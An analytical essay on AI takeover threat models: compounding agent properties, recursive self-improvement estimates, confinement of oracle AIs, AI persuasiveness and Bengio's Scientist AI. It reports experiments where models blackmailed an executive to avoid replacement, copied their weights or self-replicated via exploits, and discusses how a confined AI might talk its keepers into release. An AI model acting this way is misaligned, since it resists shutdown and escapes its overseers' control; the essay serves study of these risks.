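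Humans could lose power to AI even if no agent seeks it. A bank that lets a program approve loans saves money, and its competitors then have to do the same or charge more. Bales and colleagues also mention that people might give up power voluntarily, for instance when armed forces hand control of drones to AI. Each decision can be sensible on its own, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that many such decisions could add up, and that losses in one area could weaken people in another. For example, workers who can no longer threaten to strike also lose influence over the government that might have protected their jobs.

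Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied on LessWrong that he was sceptical of this outcome if developers can make each AI system do what its user intends at little extra cost. People could then ask their own systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to look after their interests, and shareholders in the new companies would keep their shares. This reply is strong for people with property and working political institutions, but weaker for those whose only bargaining power was their labour. For example, an honest AI adviser could explain to a dismissed loan officer why the bank no longer needs her, but the explanation would not restore her bargaining power.

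Losing influence is also not always a disaster. Thorstad cites work by Adam Bales that distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment, many of which could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, train passengers have very little control over the train, and most are happy with that, though they keep some power because they can get off at the next station and the railway company needs their fares.

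Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on historical comparisons and economic reasoning, because nobody has yet observed the whole process they describe. One possible sign of it would be a long fall in workers' share of national income, but that share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker unions or higher rents. This measure would also miss cases such as a loan officer who keeps her job and salary but approves whatever a program recommends.

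## Why the properties are argued to reinforce one another

A bakery chain that lets a program run its pricing still has four ways to head off trouble. Its staff can check what the program learns from, test the program itself, approve its actions before they take effect, and make sure that it gains nothing by working against them. The argument for treating the four properties as a single threat starts from the observation that each of them removes one of these checks:

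1. A system that gathers its own information learns things that nobody selected or checked.
2. A system that modifies itself may no longer be the system that people tested.
3. A system that acts on other computers without approval can do harm before anyone sees what it is doing.
4. A system that competes with people can gain by getting around their controls.
5. Each property makes the others more effective.
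6. A system with all four properties is therefore more dangerous than the four separate dangers added together.

The first four premises more or less follow from the definitions, so the dispute is mainly about the last two. The conclusion can be true even if the fifth premise is false. Suppose a harmful action has to get past four checks, each of which stops 90% of harmful actions independently of the others. One in 10,000 harmful actions then succeeds. Removing one check raises that to one in 1,000, an increase of nine in 10,000, and four such increases add up to 36 in 10,000. Removing all four checks together has a much larger effect, because every harmful action then succeeds.

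The properties reinforce one another when any one of the four checks could prevent the same harm, because the harm then occurs only if all four fail. If each check prevented a different harm, the dangers would simply add up. Real systems include both cases. A planted instruction on a web page can make the bakery program report a false flour price without any help from the other properties, but running up a debt with a cloud provider and hiding it from the accounts department requires several of them. The checks are also less independent in practice, since one overworked manager may be responsible for all of them.

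A direct test would compare the harm done by otherwise identical agents, each with a different one of the sixteen possible combinations of the four properties. None of the experiments described above did this. Anthropic's test of whether models would leak company secrets came closest, but it varied only two pressures, and both fall under one property, competition with humans.

### Six pairs

The fifth premise is easier to judge one pair of properties at a time. Information gathering and self-modification reinforce each other because what a program reads can change how it works later. Suppose the bakery program reads a false claim that rye bread is unsafe after one day. If it uses the claim to answer one question, only that answer is affected, but if it saves the claim as a rule, it will throw away good bread every evening, even after the website corrects the page. An error can also outlast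 the system that made it. Scribner (2026) reports in *What "RSI" means* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement) that researchers have found some unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data.

A program that can both search and act can use what it finds straight away. Suppose it finds a supplier's password in an old e-mail. If it can only write reports, a manager will read about the password and may warn the supplier. If it can log in to other systems, it can use the password to look through order books that no search engine covers, and may find more passwords there.

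When a program changes itself and also acts without approval, a bad change can do damage many times before anyone has enough data to notice. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, gives an example from computer chess. A programmer who expects a new version to play 1% better needs more than 10,000 games against the old version to confirm it, which takes a home computer about a day. That estimate is optimistic, because the new version wins 5,050 to 4,950 in Turchin's example, and it would win at least that many games about one time in six if the two programs were equally good. If a bakery chain's program rewrote its ordering rule every night, it would replace a slightly worse rule long before the chain could detect the loss.

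Competition gives a system a use for information that would otherwise be harmless. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the affair mentioned in the e-mails became useful to the model because it faced replacement. The model could also send messages without approval, so the test combined three of the four properties.

Self-modification speeds up the selection that Hendrycks describes. If people write every version of a program, a version that seeks extra resources appears only when someone writes one, but a thousand programs that edit themselves will produce new variants every day. Scribner describes the fear that, among self-improving systems able to copy themselves, selection would favor those that acquire computing power and money.

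The last pair is unapproved action and competition. If a wholesaler releases its morning delivery slots at midnight, a program that can book without approval will take the best ones within a second, while the owner of a small bakery is asleep. A program that needs approval has the same reason to book them, but it has to wait until a manager wakes up. Access to other machines can also determine whether an agent trades for resources or seizes them, as it did for the agent with a surviving copy.

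These mechanisms are plausible, and parts of some have occurred in experiments. However, an example of how two properties could reinforce each other does not show how strongly they do. Researchers have tried hardest to quantify the combination of self-modification and access to more computing power.

### Demski on processing power

Demski's answers to Kruel contain a clear example of two properties achieving together what one could not achieve alone. Kruel asked about a rapid rise to massively superhuman intelligence, assuming the system had a fast internet connection. Demski thought of intelligence as a combination of processing power and knowledge. He expected the system to keep gaining knowledge through the connection but run short of processing power, which it could not increase by modifying itself. He therefore put the chance of it becoming massively superhuman within hours, days or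 five years very near zero, though he thought it might become superhuman to a lesser degree within five years.

If the system copied itself or gained processing power in some other way, his estimates rose to 1% within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years. He assumed a system with adult abilities, and added 20 years for one that started out like a child.

These are one person's guesses, and his claim that self-modification does not help with a shortage of processing power now looks too strong. A reader called Thomas suggested at the time that an AI might find ways to do much more with the same processors, and people have since done something similar. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and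 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. However, the people who found these improvements had more computing power to experiment with every year, so these gains do not show how far software can improve on fixed hardware.

### A growth model

Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, and a simple version of it is enough to work through Demski's intuition. A is the quality of a system's software, and C is the computing power it has for research. The growth rate of A, meaning its percentage increase per year, is proportional to

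A^(aL − b) × C^((1 − a)L)

The other three symbols are fixed numbers. Research effort depends on both software and computing power, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on software. L measures how strongly growth responds to effort, so when L is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^b, ignoring the help that better software gives to research.

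This example uses a = 0.5, L = 1 and b = 0.7, which are illustrative values, not estimates. If C is fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so progress slows. If C doubles whenever A does, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so progress speeds up. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Computing power | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
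|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | × 0.87 | A quarter of the original | 20 years |
| Rises 32% per doubling of A | Unchanged | Unchanged | 10 years |
| Doubles with A | × 1.23 | Eight times the original | 4.7 years |

With these values, progress slows down if the AI only modifies itself and speeds up if its hardware also grows, much as Demski expected. But if a is 0.8, progress speeds up even on fixed hardware, which would prove Demski wrong. If b is 1.2, progress slows down in both cases, and extra computers only delay the slowdown.

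In the bottom row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that any number of them would take less than 5.4 years in total. That cannot happen in reality, because a new system takes time to build and train. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that researchers have neglected the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which could still be far too fast for safety testing.

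The formula is the same whoever supplies the computing power. A system could steal it or rent it with money it has earned, but its developer could also buy more. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. No system had to steal computing power for this to happen. Demski's figures therefore support a link between self-modification and hardware more strongly than one between self-modification and unilateral action. Unilateral action matters most when the owners become worried and want to hold C down, because a system that can get computers elsewhere can keep adding them after the owners stop buying.

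Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study the lawful route. In their model, better AI raises economic output, and higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, growth became infinite within six years after AI had taken over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as automation advanced fast enough. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows how adding a little automation outside software could make growth explosive.

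### Estimates of the feedback

The dispute over the real values is partly about what to measure. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) focuses on the returns to research. The returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. When the returns are above 1, each round of improvement leads to a bigger one.

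In the growth model above, the returns are L/b, or about 1.4, if computing power grows along with the number of researchers, but only aL/b, or about 0.7, if it does not. Someone could therefore measure the returns correctly during a hardware boom and still be wrong about what AI researchers would achieve on a fixed set of machines.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers what would happen if companies could run thousands or millions of AI researchers. He says that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations today. The change would be like going from one family working on AI to a city the size of New York. But the AI researchers would all need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024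 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

They also describe two attempts to find out how much a shortage of computing power would matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better algorithms had multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year in the largest training runs but by only 1.5 a year in small ones. If this difference comes from the algorithms themselves, an AI system that discovers better ones may need a bigger computer to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the difference may instead have arisen because researchers looked for algorithms suited to the large computers they expected to have.

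#### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how strong the feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The third is the effect of ability on research. They found almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

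For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the staff probably overestimated, which would make the true figure lower still. But they also expect the effect to have grown over the period, so the latest points may have added more than this average.

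Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" in a 2026 note published by METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could come from the productivity figure. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains replace the fourfold gain, their method gives 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. That overlaps with Naam's range, although he did his own calculation.

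Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models did on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was about the same in July 2026 as over the first seven months of the year. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours, though Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ. OpenAI's data are good evidence that AI could not yet do long research projects alone, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because a model that needs frequent help can still make human researchers much faster.

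#### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated more broadly that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly through models assisting people, and saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and had little confidence in its finding about bottlenecks.

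Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the evidence could show competitors how to go faster. Some of the models METR examined had not been released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

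*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, for judging whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. A doubling of speed does not settle whether the number is above 1, because progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as a company hiring more people. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

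METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from *faster growth* in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Training compute may still have been growing, so METR's report does not test Demski's claim about a system with fixed processing power.

Employees told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such a doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up each employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

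Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises two predictions about how the loop will develop. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, since each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become very good at AI research the same way it became good at mathematics, by checking its answers and practising thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

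Patel's figure covers only labour, which is one part of research. With a = 0.5 and fixed computing power, 50 times the labour would speed up progress about sevenfold. That would still be a very large change, though the gain would shrink as ideas got harder to find. There is fairly strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but not enough to tell whether the process would continue on its own.

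### Too many conditions?

Some critics accept that the properties could reinforce one another but doubt that they will occur together. Every condition added to a story makes it less probable, and this story has a lot of conditions. Demski used this kind of reasoning when he told Kruel how likely a badly made AI was to cause human extinction. He listed five conditions and gave each a rough probability:

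| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system is autonomous, meaning that it has or forms long-term goals | .1 |
| Nobody has socialised it | .1 |
| It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | .9 |
| It has a goal that implies human extinction | .5 |
| It has no peers of similar ability | .1 |

The product is .1 × .1 × .9 × .5 × .1 = .00045. Demski rounded it up to .001 to allow for other routes to the same outcome. His first published version had an extra factor of .1, which made the result ten times smaller, and he corrected it after a reader noticed.

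Demski also had doubts about the method. He had once started from the position that AI was terribly risky and then looked for reasons to lower his estimate. In the interview, he had again listed factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them, so each one lowered the result. He wondered whether this reflected the real situation or was a form of anchoring, in which a person's starting point influences the final estimate. His worry was justified, because anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a probability well below 1.

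His first factor, autonomy, also needs updating. Demski expected companies to concentrate on systems without lasting goals, but many now sell agents. Bengio points out that Auto-GPT, an early program built around a language model, showed how easily people can turn a chatbot into an agent with goals. If autonomy is certain, the product rises tenfold to .0045. That uses the highest possible value for the factor, which may be too high because Demski meant long-term goals, and an agent that spends an afternoon fixing software may not have any.

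Wei Dai questioned the second factor because he did not understand why Demski thought socialisation would work nine times out of ten, given how much it required of the system. If it works only half the time and autonomy is certain, the product is .0225.

#### When the conditions go together

Multiplying the five numbers is correct only if each is the probability of its condition given that the earlier conditions hold. If Demski estimated them separately, the product could be much too low or too high.

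Suppose one developer in ten is reckless. A reckless developer has a 55% chance of building an autonomous system, a 55% chance of failing to socialise it and a 55% chance of being so far ahead that it has no peers. For a careful developer, each chance is 5%. Averaged over all developers, each condition still has a probability of .1, just as in Demski's list. But the probability of all three together is

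.1 × .55³ + .9 × .05³ ≈ .017

Including Demski's other two factors, the final probability is about .0075, roughly 17 times his .00045. It would be .045 if the three conditions always occurred together. If the conditions were independent, their joint probability would be .001 before including the other two factors.

One condition can also make another less likely. Demski expected companies to build autonomous systems mainly for entertainment and companionship, and thought they would take more care over these systems' goals. If autonomy lowers the chance of poor socialisation from .1 to .02, the product of his probabilities falls to .00009.

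On his last condition, Demski said that if the system does have peers, the question is whether *most* of them have goals that are bad for people. That would be unlikely for many independently designed systems with varied goals, but much more likely for copies of one model with the same faults.

One mundane reason to expect the four properties to be positively correlated is that customers want an assistant that looks things up, remembers what it has learned and then does the job without asking. Companies therefore have a reason to sell information gathering, mild self-modification and unmediated action together. The objection is still strong against predictions of extinction, which would require much more than an agent with all four properties. It is weaker against predictions of smaller harms, such as the theft of a customer database, because these require fewer conditions.

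### Bengio's formula

A formula in Bengio's FAQ allows for more than one route to disaster. It uses four statements, whose letters are unrelated to those in the growth model. All four assume that society and its regulations do not change in relevant ways.

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford. "Superhuman" means better than people at a wide range of tasks.
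- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: If A is true, someone will give such a system instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

P(A) is the probability that A is true, and so on. The approximate risk is

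P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

The middle factor is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. With invented values of .5 for A, .2 each for B and C, and .9 for D, the risk is .5 × .36 × .1 = .018. Leaving out B (deliberate misuse), as the four-part claim does, lowers the risk to .5 × .2 × .1 = .01. Adding a second route therefore raises the risk, whereas each further condition in Demski's list could only lower it.

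Bengio recommends calculating the risk for each set of plausible values and then averaging the results, rather than multiplying the average values. The two methods give different results when the values are correlated. Suppose half of a group of experts put P(A), the middle factor and the chance that defences fail at .9 each, and the other half put all three at .1. Averaging the two halves' results gives about .37, while multiplying the average answers gives only .125.

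He also writes that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. That is right if the risk of misuse or a careless instruction is small to begin with. But if a million people have access and each has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a disastrous instruction, someone almost certainly will. With only 1,000 users, the chance falls to about 1%, a reduction by a factor of 100 rather than 1,000.

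## Whether intelligence alone would be enough

If the four properties matter more than intelligence, a stupid program with some of them should be able to do great harm, and this has already happened. A brilliant program with none of them should also be fairly safe. That case is mostly a thought experiment, but people have argued about it for decades.

### A worm with no intelligence

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone having to open a file. This one relied on a few fixed tricks, such as exploiting a flaw in common mail software and guessing weak passwords. Before installing itself on a machine, it checked whether another copy was already running there. Administrators could have kept it out by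 faking a copy, so Morris programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. That was so often that copies piled up until many machines could do nothing but run them.

The Morris worm is usually estimated to have hit 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, though this was little more than a guess. Estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. NotPetya, a far more destructive worm, spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and scrambled the disks of computers at companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

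A program can do enormous harm with no intelligence of its own. The Morris worm had parts of the dangerous combination. It acted on other people's machines without approval, took computing time from their owners, and gathered a little information by reading lists of neighbouring machines. Morris said he had not meant to cause damage, so his worm fits this threat model better than NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military.

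But the worm depended on Morris's intelligence, because it could only exploit the flaws he had chosen in the ways he had programmed. Programmers took it apart and published fixes within days, and it could not find another way in. The Qwen model that copied itself across four machines in the Palisade Research experiment used a different flaw for each break-in. A program that could do that on real networks would keep spreading after its victims had fixed the first flaw.

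### A brilliant system behind a locked door

The opposite case is a system that can only answer questions, which researchers call an oracle. The isolated chemistry program is an example. However intelligent an oracle is, it can do no harm if nobody reads its answers, so intelligence alone is not sufficient in the strictest sense.

People would still act on an oracle's answers. Suppose a hospital asks one for a new antibiotic and receives forty pages of instructions that its chemists can follow but not fully understand. If they make the drug, the oracle has in effect acted through them. Having people approve each step is a weak safeguard if they can't tell what the steps will do together.

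The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought in 1993 that confining an advanced AI would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that, over years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free.

Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom make a similar argument in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They write that confinement sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence, and that people should not be confident of winning. They add that confinement may only delay the danger, because other teams are probably close behind any team that builds and confines such a system. Those teams may be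 less careful, and governments may care more about winning the race than about safety.

The point about other teams is persuasive, but it does not show that the first team's oracle is dangerous, because it concerns what the other teams will build. Muehlhauser and Bostrom still recommend confinement as an extra precaution during development, and their research questions include whether an advanced AI could answer questions without having a superintelligent agent's dangerous abilities.

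### Does clever reasoning come with goals?

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, has no reason to escape unless it has a goal. In a published conversation, the AI risk researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how closely powerful reasoning is tied to the pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky uses the term "consequentialism" for choosing actions based on what they lead to, which he also describes as "navigating a path through time". He thinks a mind can do this without ever putting its goals into words.

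The difference between an AI that only answers questions (an oracle) and one that acts (an agent) may be smaller than it looks. An oracle that plans a cure for a disease has to search for a series of events that ends in the cure. A search good enough to get past technical obstacles may also produce a plan that gets past human objections, for example by leaving out a side effect that would make the hospital reject it.

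Ngo objected that people hold on to ideas such as honour, or an instinct against killing, without treating them as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that people are bad at noticing the goal-directed structure of their own minds. Ngo also argued more broadly that neat abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. His example was recursive self-improvement, which he thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied on too heavily. Later systems became far more capable when companies trained bigger neural networks on more computers. Yudkowsky accepted that he had overlooked this route, but said his argument had been about how AI would improve after reaching human level.

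Ngo's example is a good reason to be less confident about consequentialism, though it doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky's reply about human minds makes his view hard to test. If behaviour that seems to have no goal counts as goal-seeking that the mind has failed to notice, it is unclear what an experimenter could observe in a language model that would count against his view.

### How persuasive is AI?

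A confined system with goals could still try to persuade people to release it. Yudkowsky once played the AI in text chats with volunteers who had resolved not to release it, and some of them did so anyway. He never published the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded them.

The evidence about persuasion in general is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were chatting with. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

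| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters helped choose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved so little after the coaching that the change could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large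 as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and a partner who made more false claims hardly seemed less honest to them.

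In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

#### From survey participants to keepers

These results make the worry about confinement harder to dismiss. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. An oracle's keeper would also communicate with it by text chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that misaligned systems could sway the people who audit them.

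But giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than breaking a safety rule. A keeper would know that he was talking to an AI, would have reason to distrust it and might lose his job for giving in. The models were also told to persuade, so the experiments measured their ability to persuade rather than whether they were inclined to manipulate people. Restricting the length and speed of an oracle's answers would help, but the oracle would still be as persuasive as an elite debater.

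The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal for elections but much less for confinement, because a keeper who connects an oracle to the internet cannot undo it by changing his mind a month later.

A keeper also has to refuse every time. As with an agent that keeps modifying itself, a 1% chance of failure in each conversation adds up to a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 conversations. If two keepers have to agree in the same conversation and their weaknesses are independent, the chance over 100 conversations drops to about 1%. But the same argument could persuade both keepers, in which case the second adds little protection.

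Persuasiveness is also distinct from raw intelligence. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people in which very small models, after extra training, could match the persuasiveness of massive ones. A system may therefore be able to persuade people without being clever in other respects. Developers also have some control over how persuasive a system is, because they decide whether to train it for persuasion.

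### Intelligence as a service

William Uther, one of Kruel's respondents, thought that people confuse intelligence with motivation because humans have both. Employees have their own goals, he said, so an employer has to spend time persuading them to work towards the employer's. He argued that an AI can be useful without being cleverer than a person, because it applies all of its intelligence to its user's goals without having to be persuaded. He added that most researchers were working on artificial intelligence rather than "artificial self-motivation", and that an off switch is easy to build. His account describes a calculator or a translation program very well, but it describes less well the models that copied their weights or blackmailed an executive in the experiments above.

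In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extends the same distinction to the whole economy. He describes very capable AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a kind of task, with agents as one product among many. He gives translation as an example of a safe service that could become superintelligent. A translator needs to know a great deal about the world to choose the right word, but that knowledge doesn't give it a reason to do anything except translate.

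Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that any level of intelligence can serve any goal, which is a good reply to people who expect a clever machine to be moral. Drexler accepts the principle but uses it against them, pointing out that "any goal" includes narrow ones, such as finishing a page by noon. A system with such a goal has much less use for extra resources than one whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible.

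His treatment of advice partly addresses the worry about manipulative oracles. Suppose an adviser can offer a bakery chain an honest plan worth £100,000, which the manager has a 50% chance of accepting, or a plan worth £80,000 with a scare story attached, which she has a 90% chance of accepting. An adviser trained to raise the chain's actual profit will choose the scare story, because its expected profit is £72,000, compared with £50,000 for the honest plan. An adviser trained on what each plan would earn *if* the manager followed it will recommend the honest plan, because her decision no longer affects its score.

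This solution works only if companies want it. Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. He also warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents or give bad actors more power. His account shows that great intelligence is possible without the four properties, but people may still build systems that have them.

### Scientist AI

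Bengio has set out to build a system that understands the world without acting on it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its world model produces theories that could explain the data, and a second part answers questions by weighting each theory by its probability.

The weighing follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely a theory was beforehand by how well it predicts the data. Suppose bread sales have fallen, and the only two explanations are bad weather, with a prior probability of 70%, and a new rival shop, with 30%. A fall this large would happen 10% of the time in bad weather and 40% of the time with a new rival. The products are 0.07 and 0.12, so the rival is now the better explanation, at 63% to 37%. If sales have a 90% chance of recovering next week after bad weather but only a 20% chance with a rival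 in town, the system's answer is

0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.2 ≈ 0.46

An agent would go on to do something about the rival. Scientist AI stops at 46%.

Even a forecast can change events, for instance if a prediction that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. They want scientists to use the system for research and for designing safer AI. They also propose using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an agent is about to take and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

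In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a mathematical safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main features of the design. First, the system learns to separate "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so from a website's false warning about rye bread it learns only that somebody made the claim. Second, training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. Separate code that people can inspect handles any searches or tool use the wider system needs.

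*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and the proof assumes that such patterns are rare at the start and that training does not favour them. The result depends heavily on the assumption that they are rare. Suppose a disaster requires ten wrong answers, and the system has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten happen together once in ten billion times. If a single unplanned gap in the data causes all ten, they happen together one time in ten and do as much damage as deliberate lies would.

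In September 2026, LawZero received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, partly for the computing power it needs to do this research at scale, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. For now, the case for Scientist AI rests much more on mathematics than on experience with a system as capable as the leading agents.

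The proof covers harmful aims that arise inside the predictor, but someone could still use the predictor to build an agent. A programmer could write a short loop that uses it to find which of a thousand actions is most likely to make money, carries out that action and repeats. The program as a whole would pursue money, even though the predictor would be no more goal-directed than before.

### Why people turn tools into agents

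Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will have strong reasons to write that loop. The first is commercial, because a company that lets its system act directly will be faster and cheaper than one that has to wait for someone to act on its system's advice. The second is that agents can also be better at thinking, because they choose which data to look at, which calculations to run and what to practise.

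A simple search problem illustrates the second reason. Suppose a bakery wants to find which of 1,000 possible prices is the highest its customers will pay for a loaf, and that they always buy at or below that price. A program that chooses which price to try can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs ten trials. If it has to learn from prices that someone else set in random order, it needs about 670 trials on average.

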